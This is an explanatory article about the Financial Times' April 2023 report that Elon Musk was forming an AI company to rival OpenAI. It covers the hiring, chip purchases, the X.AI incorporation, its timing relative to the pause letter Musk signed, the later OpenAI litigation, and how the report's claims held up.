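# The Financial Times report of April 2023 on Elon Musk's plan for an AI company

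## What did the Financial Times report in April 2023?

On 14 April 2023 the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, reported that Elon Musk was planning an artificial intelligence company to compete with OpenAI, the San Francisco firm that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Musk already ran the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the social network Twitter. The FT wrote that he was hiring researchers, talking to investors and buying chips for the new company. Three weeks earlier he had signed the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In July he announced the company under the name xAI.

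In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers users' typed questions and requests. Its answers are usually fluent but sometimes wrong. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, essentially by repeatedly predicting the next word and adjusting to reduce its errors. OpenAI's most capable model that spring was GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023.

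Training such a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens. AI developers adopted them because they greatly speed up the calculations behind deep learning, as Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) explained that week. Nvidia, a Californian company, makes most of the GPUs that AI developers use.

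### Musk's break with OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, with himself and Sam Altman, later its chief executive, as co-chairs. Musk left the board in February 2018. In public, both he and OpenAI attributed his departure to a conflict of interest, since Tesla was developing its own AI for self-driving cars and would compete for the same engineers. But Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), which draws on eight people familiar with the events, reports that Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and offered to take it over and run it himself. When Altman and the other founders refused, Musk left and stopped funding OpenAI, having paid about $100 million of the roughly $1 billion he had promised over several years.

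OpenAI (2024) later published its own timeline, with emails. In it, the quarrel starts in autumn 2017, when the founders were planning a for-profit company and Musk asked for a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control. OpenAI released the timeline while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a strong reason to pick emails that hurt him. (A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).) Still, many of the words are Musk's own, and they match the account from Semafor's sources that the break was about control and money.

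When Musk set out to build the OpenAI rival that the FT reported on, he had a fair idea of the cost from this correspondence. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote to him that the organisation needed to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. In December 2018, ten months after leaving, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

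OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft less than six months later. ChatGPT's success made Musk furious, according to Semafor's sources, and in December 2022 he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data stream. He also complained publicly that the company had become a profit-seeking arm of Microsoft and was training its AI to be "woke", by which he meant politically correct at the expense of truth.

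### What the article claimed

The FT reported that Musk was assembling a team of AI researchers and engineers. It named Igor Babuschkin, a researcher who had recently left Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind, and put the number of others at about half a dozen. It also reported that Musk was recruiting from leading laboratories, including DeepMind. Its sources were people familiar with Musk's plans, according to a Reuters summary that TechCentral published the next day. Bloomberg's summary, which Transport Topics published as *Elon Musk Plans Startup to Rival OpenAI, Report Says*, described the sources as anonymous.

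The FT had a source closer to events for its reporting on funding. Musk was discussing the venture with some SpaceX and Tesla investors who might back it, and a person with direct knowledge of the talks told the paper that "a bunch of people are investing in it" and "it's real and they are excited about it", as quoted by VentureBeat. This goes further than the FT's own sentence, which said only that Musk was talking to investors. People with direct knowledge of a fundraising often have some part in it, so the source's enthusiasm should be treated with some caution. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg gave a sum or named an investor when summarising the article.

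The FT reported that Musk had also secured thousands of GPUs from Nvidia. According to Business Today's *Elon Musk plans AI startup to rival OpenAI, says report* (2023), they were for building a large language model. The company would be separate from Musk's existing ones, but it might train its model on Twitter's content and use Tesla's computing power. Using Tesla's resources would have revived the 2018 conflict of interest in a more serious form, because Tesla has public shareholders and the new company would be private. Musk had also just denied OpenAI access to Twitter's data, so a rival with that access would start with at least one resource that OpenAI lacked.

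Neither Musk nor OpenAI immediately commented. Musk also did not respond to Reuters or CNBC, and Nvidia declined to comment. The closest thing to an on-the-record confirmation dated from almost seven weeks before the report was published.

### What earlier reports had already told

On 27 February The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Musk had approached AI researchers about forming a laboratory to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. Its reporters cited two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who knew of the conversations secondhand. They also interviewed Babuschkin, whom Musk was recruiting to lead the laboratory. Babuschkin told them that the work was still in its infancy and that the goal was to improve the "reasoning abilities and the factualness" of language models, as quoted by Prakash in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I.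 company* (2023). He said the objective was not a chatbot with fewer restrictions, which Musk's tweets had suggested.

On 11 April, three days before the FT's article, Business Insider reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project inside Twitter. Summarising the report, Tom's Hardware wrote that the project involved a large language model and was at an early stage, that Twitter had hired Babuschkin and a second DeepMind engineer, Manuel Kroiss, and that the chips would most likely go into the company's data centre in Atlanta. The model's purpose was unclear. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project*, Business Insider's sources thought it could improve Twitter's search or advertising. Either would be a much more modest aim than competing with OpenAI.

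The FT's article contained less news than the reaction to it suggests. Earlier reports had covered the hiring, Babuschkin's role and the wish to rival ChatGPT in February, and Semafor had written in March that Musk aimed to launch a start-up. The talks with investors, including backers of SpaceX, seem to have been new. They are the most important part of the article because Musk would need investors' money to start a company, but not to improve Twitter's search box.

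The FT also reported that Musk had obtained the chips for the start-up, whereas Business Insider had said they were for a Twitter project. Both accounts could be true if Musk placed separate orders, or if the project began inside Twitter and was being moved out. The hiring points to the second explanation, since Babuschkin appears in both stories. Before the FT published, Data Center Dynamics had observed that the reports left it unclear whether Musk had bought the GPUs himself or through Twitter. The question was of some importance because Twitter was short of money and had investors besides Musk.

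Musk discussed GPU purchases that week in an interview with the BBC on Twitter Spaces, the network's live audio service. "It seems like everyone and their dog is buying GPUs at this point," he said, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut. "Twitter and Tesla are certainly buying GPUs." He didn't say how many they were buying or why, and he didn't mention a third company. His reply fits Business Insider's version slightly better than the FT's, but it is consistent with both.

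### What 10,000 chips would cost

The price depends on the model of chip, which Business Insider's sources did not specify. CNBC published a story about Nvidia's prices on the same day as the FT's article, and Newsio (2023) reprinted it. The A100, the older and widely used chip, cost roughly $10,000. Some retailers had offered its successor, the H100, for around $36,000, and sellers on eBay were asking between $39,995 and just under $46,000.

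Ten thousand A100s would cost about $100 million. The same number of H100s would cost $360 million at the retail price and between $400 million and $460 million at eBay prices. These figures cover only the chips, not the buildings, cabling or electricity.

Business Insider's sources put the cost at tens of millions of dollars, or less than $10,000 a chip. Tom's Hardware pointed out that buyers of thousands of units get special rates, and a small discount on A100s would bring the total under $100 million. For H100s, the discount from $36,000 would have to exceed 70 per cent, which is hard to believe when people were reselling the chip at a premium. Tom's Hardware nonetheless guessed that Twitter would use H100s or something similar. It cited a retail price of more than $10,000, but that minimum is so far below CNBC's figures that it is little help. More likely, the order consisted mainly of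 A100s or cheaper chips, or the reported sum covered only part of it.

Microsoft had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on tens of thousands of A100s to help build ChatGPT, according to the same CNBC story. An order of 10,000 GPUs would bring Musk close to that scale and be enough for a serious attempt at a large language model. But even the highest estimate of the order's cost, $460 million, is well short of the billions a year that he had told OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed. This is another reason to regard the investor talks as the most important part of the FT's story.

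Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 1.6 per cent on 14 April after falling earlier in the session, and Bloomberg attributed part of the gain to the FT's report. A one-day move of that size is weak evidence that traders took the order seriously.

### Who found the name X.AI

The company's name became public on the same Friday, and news outlets disagree about which newspaper to credit. The FT's story was out by early afternoon in New York, judging by the timestamp on Business Today's write-up. VentureBeat says the Wall Street Journal reported later that day that Musk had incorporated a company named X.AI in Nevada in March. The Verge says the Journal was the first to report the filing, and Silicon Republic says it was the first to obtain it. Engadget's *Elon Musk has created his own artificial intelligence company* credits both papers, while the Guardian cites the FT for the same records.

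The FT probably added the name X.AI to its article after publication. An early text lacks it, and neither Bloomberg nor CNBC mentioned it when they summarised the FT's claims. Reuters did, but took it from the state filing, not the FT. Newspapers revise their online stories through the day, and the Guardian may well have worked from a later version. On this evidence, the Journal has the better claim to the discovery, although Nevada's register is public and FT reporters could have found the entry on their own.

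SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's online business portal printed on 14 April, lists X.AI Corp. as an active corporation formed on 9 March 2023. The company submitted two documents that day, its articles of incorporation as a for-profit business and an "initial list". The page does not name the officers, but reporters who saw the filing identified Musk as the sole director and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, as secretary. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* adds that the company was registered in Las Vegas and had authorised the sale of 100 million shares. That figure is only the maximum number of shares the company may issue, so it does not show whether anyone had invested yet.

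Birchall had also registered a corporation on Musk's instructions in September 2017, during the quarrel over control of OpenAI. Musk meant that corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to be OpenAI's new for-profit form. Musk also had a habit of using the letter X in names. He had recently merged Twitter into X Corp., which was named after the "everything app" he wanted to build and was separate from X.AI Corp.

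In addition to the filing, the Journal reported that Musk had recruited a scientist from DeepMind but had had little success recruiting OpenAI's staff, according to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk starts possible OpenAI competitor*. The people with the most direct experience of building ChatGPT were therefore mostly staying at OpenAI, which qualifies the FT's account of a team coming together. Altman responded to the Journal's story on Twitter with one word, "Concerning", which Musk had posted in February about one of ChatGPT's refusals.

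Nothing in the register connected X.AI with the start-up the FT had described. Reuters reasonably cautioned that the link was unclear, though the name, the date and the two officers made a coincidence unlikely. Within days, Musk talked openly in a television interview about a ChatGPT rival he called TruthGPT (Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*, 2023). When he launched xAI in July, Fortune (2023) recalled the March incorporation and the FT's article as steps towards it. OpenAI's timeline also dates the start of xAI to March 2023.

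## How does the plan fit with the pause letter Musk had signed?

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, governments should step in and "institute a moratorium", according to the extracts in Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023).

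The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not on AI research in general. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and train new ones up to GPT-4's level. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, FLI explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to go further. In response to complaints that the meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear, it suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, since most researchers regard computation as a good proxy for a model's power.

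### Musk's part in the letter

The FT credited Musk with leading the letter, which overstates his role. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, helped lead the effort. Bengio's name comes first among the prominent signatories in FLI's copy of the letter, though headline writers preferred Musk's.

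By 31 March FLI had counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. Two weeks before the FT's article, then, Musk was already one of over 3,000. (Pranksters had added some false names at the start, but Musk's signature was real and he has never disowned it.)

FLI had some reason to play down its ties to Musk, who was an early donor. In January 2015 he promised it $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, also lists the Musk Foundation among FLI's funders in its entry *Future of Life Institute*, without giving a sum. But the same entry records a 2021 gift of $665.8 million in cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, more than 66 times Musk's pledge. Even if Musk's money once bought him influence,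 FLI did not need that money in 2023.

### The order of events

The dates matter more than the money:

- On 27 February, The Information reported Musk's recruiting.
- On 9 March, Musk's company came into existence in Nevada, according to SilverFlume.
- On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4.
- On 22 March, FLI dated its letter. The press took it up a week later.
- On 14 April, the FT published its article.

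Musk founded his company before he signed the letter, though some coverage of the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI reverses the order. The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, puts his signature shortly before the incorporation. Since FLI named GPT-4 in the letter, Musk can hardly have signed it before 14 March, and by then his company was at least five days old. The order matters because, if he had signed first, he could say that he asked for a pause, watched the laboratories ignore it and only then decided to compete.

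That leaves three explanations of why he signed: he wanted to slow OpenAI down, he wanted a pause but did not expect one, or he gave the matter little thought.

### A way to stall OpenAI

OpenAI made the first of these charges in court in April 2025, when it filed counterclaims against Musk, who was suing it over its move away from non-profit status. OpenAI (2025) alleged that "days after the clandestine incorporation of his nascent competitor" Musk had "noisily supported" a six-month moratorium. Its lawyers wrote that the effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

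The terms of the letter give this some support. A limit set at GPT-4 would have held back only companies ready to train something better, most obviously OpenAI. Musk's company had no model, so it could have spent the six months hiring, buying chips and training without reaching the limit. He also had a motive, since he was angry at ChatGPT's success, and in July he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

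FLI answered a similar worry about foreign rivals by arguing that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It was certainly too short for xAI, which took almost eight months from incorporation to show its first model to outsiders. But xAI could have benefited from a pause without catching up, because the pause would have cut OpenAI's lead by up to six months.

The charge is weaker on who did what. FLI, not Musk, chose the threshold, which was the feature of the letter that suited him best. OpenAI's lawyers leave FLI out of the passage and attribute to Musk a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" that FLI's staff had written. They also call the whole request a moratorium, a word FLI used for what governments should do if the laboratories failed to act. OpenAI states at the head of the filing that it alleges everything beyond its own knowledge and acts, which includes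 Musk's motives, "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but has not yet proved.

Musk's lawyers moved to dismiss the counterclaims in May 2025. OpenAI's claims of unfair competition and interference with its business rested on later conduct, such as Musk's letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025), the lawyers argued that such letters were lawful under California's litigation privilege and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which shields people from liability for petitioning the government. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Musk* (2025), adds that they called part of OpenAI's reasoning "circular". In June they described the counterclaims as a "crisis-comms campaign", as MLex's *Musk files reply for dismissal of OpenAI's US counterclaims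 over for-profit status* (2025) reported. These legal grounds for dismissal do not explain why Musk signed a call for a pause when he had just founded an AI company.

### A company as the fallback

Musk gave his own explanation on 12 July 2023, the day he launched xAI, in a conversation with two members of Congress on Twitter Spaces. He said he would "press pause" on really advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way", by which he meant one that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible.

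A month earlier, Musk had been franker about his expectations. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he told the VivaTech conference in Paris, but he had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports the remark and also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling the problem one of "collective action".

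Pichai's phrase shows how someone could sincerely hold both positions. If Musk most wanted every laboratory to stop, but would rather join a race than leave it to people he distrusted, he would sign a request for everyone to stop. He would also build his own AI if he expected the others to refuse. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google that year to warn about the technology, reasoned similarly when he declined to support the pause, arguing that if the research did not happen in America, it would happen in China.

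Musk's history fits this ranking. He donated to FLI and helped found OpenAI in 2015, long before ChatGPT existed, so envy of it can't explain either act. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 about Musk's farewell meeting with staff in February 2018. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Achiam said that Musk seemed to want to build human-level AI very fast because he feared that somebody else would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him this was reckless, and Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam owns a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million and had no reason to flatter Musk, so his testimony is useful evidence that Musk had this fear, though not that his response to it was wise.

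The timing is again a problem. In July, Musk spoke as if he had turned to building AI after seeing that nobody would stop, but the company was founded before the letter came out. His explanation holds only if he had given up on a pause before he publicly asked for one. That is possible, and his remark in Paris suggests it, but it makes the company look more like a plan already under way than a fallback.

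He also passed up the chance to make a pause more likely. FLI argued that laboratories might want to stop but feared their competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. Musk could have offered to hold back his new laboratory if the others did the same, though he would have had to disclose that it existed. The offer would have been a small concession, since the company had no model, but it would have shown which outcome he preferred.

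His views on regulation are harder to determine. He had signed a letter asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. In July he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving to oversight, but in the same conversation he predicted AI smarter than any human within five or six years, so the learning could take up much of the time before such AI arrived. Yet in Paris he had called for strong regulation, and in November he told the British prime minister that having "a referee" was a good thing.

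### A signature that cost nothing

William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Musk in federal court in Oakland, California, on 30 April 2026 why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed, according to The Verge's live blog.

By then Musk had an interest in making the letter sound trivial, but the description is accurate. Signing committed him to nothing, and FLI had no means of enforcing a pause. Within days, FLI acknowledged that some signatories did not fully agree with the text. Even Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down.

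Musk's answer also falls short in light of Tegmark's aim. The letter was meant to change what people felt able to say, so it relied mostly on famous names, and Musk's was the most famous on it. Signing required little of him, but his signature was valuable to FLI. It persuaded people partly because he appeared to be a knowledgeable outsider who had left OpenAI five years before.

If signing the letter required no sacrifice from Musk, his signature is poor evidence of his motive, because he could have signed either out of fear of AI or to hold OpenAI back for six months. Only an act that required a greater sacrifice would show which it was.

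### Would xAI have broken the letter's terms?

One way to judge the fit is to look at when xAI released its first model, Grok-1. A six-month pause from 22 March 2023 would have ended on 22 September, and the Future of Life Institute marked the letter's "expiration" with a statement from eight signatories. Fortune (2023) reported on 3 November, about six weeks after that end date, that xAI was about to release its first AI to a select group.

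The release date does not show whether xAI kept to the letter's terms, because FLI had asked laboratories to stop training, and developers train a model before they release it. Some of the work on Grok-1 may well have fallen inside the six months. But the request covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk boasted that "in some important respects" Grok-1 was the best AI in existence, without saying which. In xAI's own published comparison, it beat GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but scored below GPT-4. So even if every laboratory had agreed to FLI's request in March, xAI could have trained Grok-1 on the same schedule.

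Musk therefore did nothing that the letter ruled out, but this doesn't show whether he sincerely wanted a pause or meant to stall OpenAI. xAI could not have overtaken GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, so it would have stayed within the letter's limit either way.

The plan conflicted with the purpose of the letter. FLI wanted laboratories to step back from a "dangerous race" to ever larger models, and Musk was adding a competitor. Fortune also recalled a line in which FLI insisted that decisions about the technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Musk is one such leader, and he responded to the failure of the pause by trusting himself with those decisions.

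### What the trial left open

At the trial, Musk told the jury that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, which by his own argument made it dangerous. The trial might have tested how seriously he took that danger, but he avoided elaborating because SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was in the quiet period before its stock-market listing.

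Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026) reported that Musk, when pressed on the for-profit status of his companies, said there was nothing wrong with having a for-profit company and that "you just can't steal a charity". This is a reasonable complaint for a donor, but it is about broken promises and does not address the safety argument against profit-seekers.

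Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also noticed the tension. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked to let experts testify that AI could end human life, she replied that it was "ironic" for his client to be creating a company "in the exact same space" despite such risks. She then told both sides to keep the dangers of AI out of the trial, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). Her remark about the irony was an aside to counsel and carries no more authority than any other observer's.

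On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as late, neither the judge nor the jury had to decide why he signed the letter or founded xAI.

### What Musk did not disclose

Musk's silence about the company is better evidence than Grok-1, because the explanations lead us to expect different behaviour from him. If he was using the letter to hold back OpenAI, he had to keep quiet about the company, since announcing it would have revealed his motive. If he wanted a pause, he had a reason to announce it, because an offer to stop carries more weight from a competitor than from a bystander. His silence therefore counts somewhat in favour of OpenAI's account.

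Musk's silence about the company does not matter much, since founders commonly say little while they are hiring and his company had no product to announce. The recruiting was also already public, because The Information had reported it before the Future of Life Institute published the letter.

OpenAI's filing describes Musk's company as secret for longer than it was. OpenAI's lawyers allege that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents, posing as the representative of a worried former donor while Musk was "building a competitor in secret". They also say that Musk criticised OpenAI on national television two weeks after getting access, and they cite an interview from mid-May, so he must have seen the documents around the start of that month. By then the FT and the Wall Street Journal had both written about the company, and Altman had publicly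 reacted.

Musk's failure to mention his AI company misled people in late March, when the letter was news and most of its readers had not heard of the company. They could reasonably have assumed he was a critic with no laboratory of his own. If he had disclosed the company in a sentence, they could have weighed his warning as a competitor's. He could have done this even if he meant every word of the letter.

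## How much of the report was borne out?

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, three months after the FT's article, with a tweet and a website. The site gave the company's goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe". *Elon Musk launches new AI company to rival OpenAI* (Capelouto, 2023) noted that the site did not say what xAI would research or sell. The FT's headline, "Elon Musk launches xAI in challenge to dominance of ChatGPT owner", still presented the company as a rival to OpenAI, as the April article had. Musk also described xAI as a rival to OpenAI two days later.

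The website listed twelve men: Musk and eleven researchers and engineers. Six of the eleven had worked at Google or DeepMind: Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu and Zihang Dai. Jimmy Ba and Guodong Zhang came from the University of Toronto, and both had interned at DeepMind. Greg Yang had worked at Microsoft and Kyle Kosic at OpenAI. The site also listed Tesla as a former employer, presumably Ross Nordeen's, since the other ten are accounted for.

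Ba was among the best known of them. He and Diederik Kingma wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal settings during training. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that it was the most-cited paper in AI, with 95,460 citations.

Silicon Republic reported that the site also claimed team members had led the development of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only one founder came from OpenAI, which makes that a bold claim and supports the Wall Street Journal's report in April that Musk was having little success recruiting there. According to McBride and Metz, Kosic said he had joined because he thought the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

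### The April claims

Seven of the FT's claims can be compared with what happened later. The paper described the use of Twitter's content and Tesla's computers only as possible, so it would not have been wrong if neither had happened.

| What the FT reported in April 2023 | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Musk was hiring AI researchers, including Babuschkin | Confirmed | Eleven founders by July, Babuschkin among them |
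| The company would build a large language model | Confirmed | Grok, released in November 2023 |
| It might train the model on Twitter's content | Confirmed | xAI trained Grok partly on data from X, the renamed Twitter |
| Musk had secured thousands of Nvidia GPUs for it | Partly confirmed | He had the chips, but xAI rented most of those it used for Grok |
| SpaceX and Tesla investors might put money in | Partly confirmed | SpaceX's backers had first refusal in 2024; the evidence on Tesla's is thinner |
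| It would be separate from his other companies | Partly confirmed | Separate in law until March 2025 |
| It might use Tesla's computing power | Not established | Musk diverted Tesla's chips to X, which is a different thing |

Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Startup Seeks to Raise $1 Billion in Equity* (2023) describes Grok as "trained on data from the X social network", formerly Twitter. At the 2026 trial, Musk said that xAI had also "partly" used distillation, which in this case meant training its model on the answers of OpenAI's models.

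### Whose chips trained Grok

In April 2023, Business Insider reported that Musk's GPUs were for Twitter, while the FT reported that they were for the start-up. Later evidence favours Business Insider, because xAI seems to have built its first model mainly on chips rented from Oracle.

At the end of May 2023 the Wall Street Journal identified X.AI as the unnamed buyer that had taken Oracle's spare server capacity earlier in the year, according to Wccftech (2023). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, confirmed the arrangement to investors on 11 December. Quartz reported him as saying that Oracle had found enough Nvidia GPUs for xAI to get the first version of Grok running, but that xAI had wanted "a lot more GPUs than we gave them". Ellison was advertising the demand for Oracle's cloud service, but as the supplier's chairman he was in a position to know what xAI had asked for and received.

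By May 2024 xAI was training Grok on 20,000 GPUs, of which 16,000 were Nvidia H100s at Oracle, according to figures from The Information cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI plans to build a "Gigafactory of Compute"* (2024). If these figures are right, at most 4,000 GPUs came from other sources. Data Center Dynamics names two, Amazon's cloud and spare capacity in X's data centres. Some of the GPUs that Twitter bought in 2023 may therefore have been used to train Grok, but most probably were not.

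Musk gave a higher number for Oracle, writing in July 2024 that xAI had contracted for 24,000 H100s there and had trained Grok-2, its second main model, on them. Fortune (2024) puts the number used for Grok-2 at only about 15,000, perhaps because xAI did not use everything it had contracted for. Either way, xAI was renting, and it did not start building a large cluster of its own, with 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, until 2024. Musk explained then that xAI had to be faster than any other AI company, which was "the only way to catch up".

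The FT was right that Musk had obtained thousands of chips and that his start-up needed them, but there is no good evidence that he bought those chips for xAI.

### Tesla's 12,000 chips

Tesla did give up computing resources to Musk's private companies, though not in the way the FT had suggested. According to an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023, Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. According to Malik (2024), in *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X*, CNBC, which published the memo's contents in June 2024, calculated that the swap delayed more than $500 million worth of processors for Tesla by months.

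The quoted part of the memo mentions X, not xAI. Fortune nonetheless writes that xAI got a head start by taking chips from Tesla's supply. This is plausible, because xAI was using X's data centres, but the memo's wording doesn't confirm it. If X was so short of H100s in December that Musk took Tesla's, the chips Twitter bought in spring 2023 were probably mostly A100s, as their reported price also suggests.

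Musk said that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on" and that they would have sat in a warehouse. US Senator Elizabeth Warren did not believe him. In a letter to Tesla's chair, Warren (2024) pointed out that Musk had told shareholders in April 2024 that Tesla would increase its Nvidia chips from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year. This contradicts him less than she suggests, since a company can plan to install 50,000 chips over a year and still lack a building for 12,000 of them in December. Her question about his loyalties is harder to answer, because Musk was deciding for both the company that gave up the chips and the company that received them.

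Warren also cites the FT's April article for the idea that xAI would train its model on Tesla's computers, but she gives no example of xAI doing this or using Tesla's data. Tesla shareholders who sued Musk in June 2024 alleged "on information and belief" that xAI had used Tesla's data or would do so. Warren has better evidence that xAI hired Tesla staff. Ethan Knight, a machine-learning scientist, left Tesla for xAI, and Musk defended the move by saying that Knight had been about to join OpenAI.

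### The investors, and a denial

The FT's source said in April 2023 that people were already investing. Public evidence of outside money appeared almost eight months later, on 5 December, when xAI told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing that it was seeking to raise $1 billion by selling shares. It had raised $134.7 million from four investors since 29 November, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Seeks To Raise $1 Billion In Equity*. The filing does not name the investors. The FT's source may have been counting promises as investments, or people may have invested earlier, outside this offering.

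Investors in X were to get a stake as well. Musk said in November 2023 that they would own 25 per cent of xAI.

More is known about the next round. In May 2024 xAI raised $6 billion at a valuation of $18 billion before the new money. The FT's report, which appeared in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI*, said that backers of Musk's other ventures, including X and SpaceX, had been given priority. One participant told the FT that investors who had raised questions about problems at those ventures were left out of the round.

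The account matches the FT's April 2023 story on SpaceX but doesn't mention Tesla's investors. It also comes from the same newspaper, again relying on anonymous sources, so it is not independent confirmation. The names of the investors are firmer evidence. Kingdom Holding of Saudi Arabia, Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital of Dubai, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital had all helped Musk buy Twitter in 2022. He was raising money from people who already knew him, as the FT had reported, and was now doing so on the scale he had once told OpenAI it needed.

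The round is also a test of the FT's sources, because Musk had denied what they told the paper. On 26 January 2024 the FT reported that xAI was in talks to raise up to $6 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. It had three sources, who warned that the terms could change, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk says his AI startup xAI is "not raising capital"* (2024). Musk replied on X the same day that the company was "not raising capital" and that he had had "no conversations with anyone in this regard".

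Four months later xAI had raised exactly the maximum the FT had named. The FT's valuation of $20 billion was also close, since it lies between the $18 billion before the investment and the $24 billion after it. The FT was less accurate about where the money would come from. Reuters' *Elon Musk says his AI startup xAI not raising capital* (2024) relays the FT's claim that xAI was talking to family offices in Hong Kong and hoping for money from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. The investors the FT named in May include two Middle Eastern firms, but no sovereign wealth fund and no family office from Hong Kong.

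Musk's denial could be literally true if other people held the talks for him, or if the talks with the eventual investors began after January. But he had also denied a report that investors had committed $500 million towards xAI's earlier goal of $1 billion. That second denial is hard to reconcile with the SEC filing, in which xAI said it had a "binding and enforceable agreement" for the sale of all the remaining shares. On fundraising, at least, the FT's unnamed sources have proved more reliable than Musk's denials. This makes the FT's report of investor talks in April 2023 more credible than its anonymous quotations alone would.

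### How long xAI stayed separate

On the day of the FT's April report, Electrek (2023) found it confusing that Musk wanted a separate AI company. He had claimed that Tesla had the strongest AI team in the world and would help to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any task a human can. Musk later explained, in remarks that Warren quotes, that some of the best AI engineers would join a start-up but not a large, established company like Tesla.

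xAI did start out as a separate company. Its website called it "a separate company from X Corp" that would "work closely with X (Twitter), Tesla, and other companies", and it soon depended on X for data, users and some of its computing. In July 2024 Musk also polled X's users on whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI, "just to test the waters".

Musk had set up xAI as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to doing some public good. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported that xAI gave up this status in May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI over its own move away from non-profit status.

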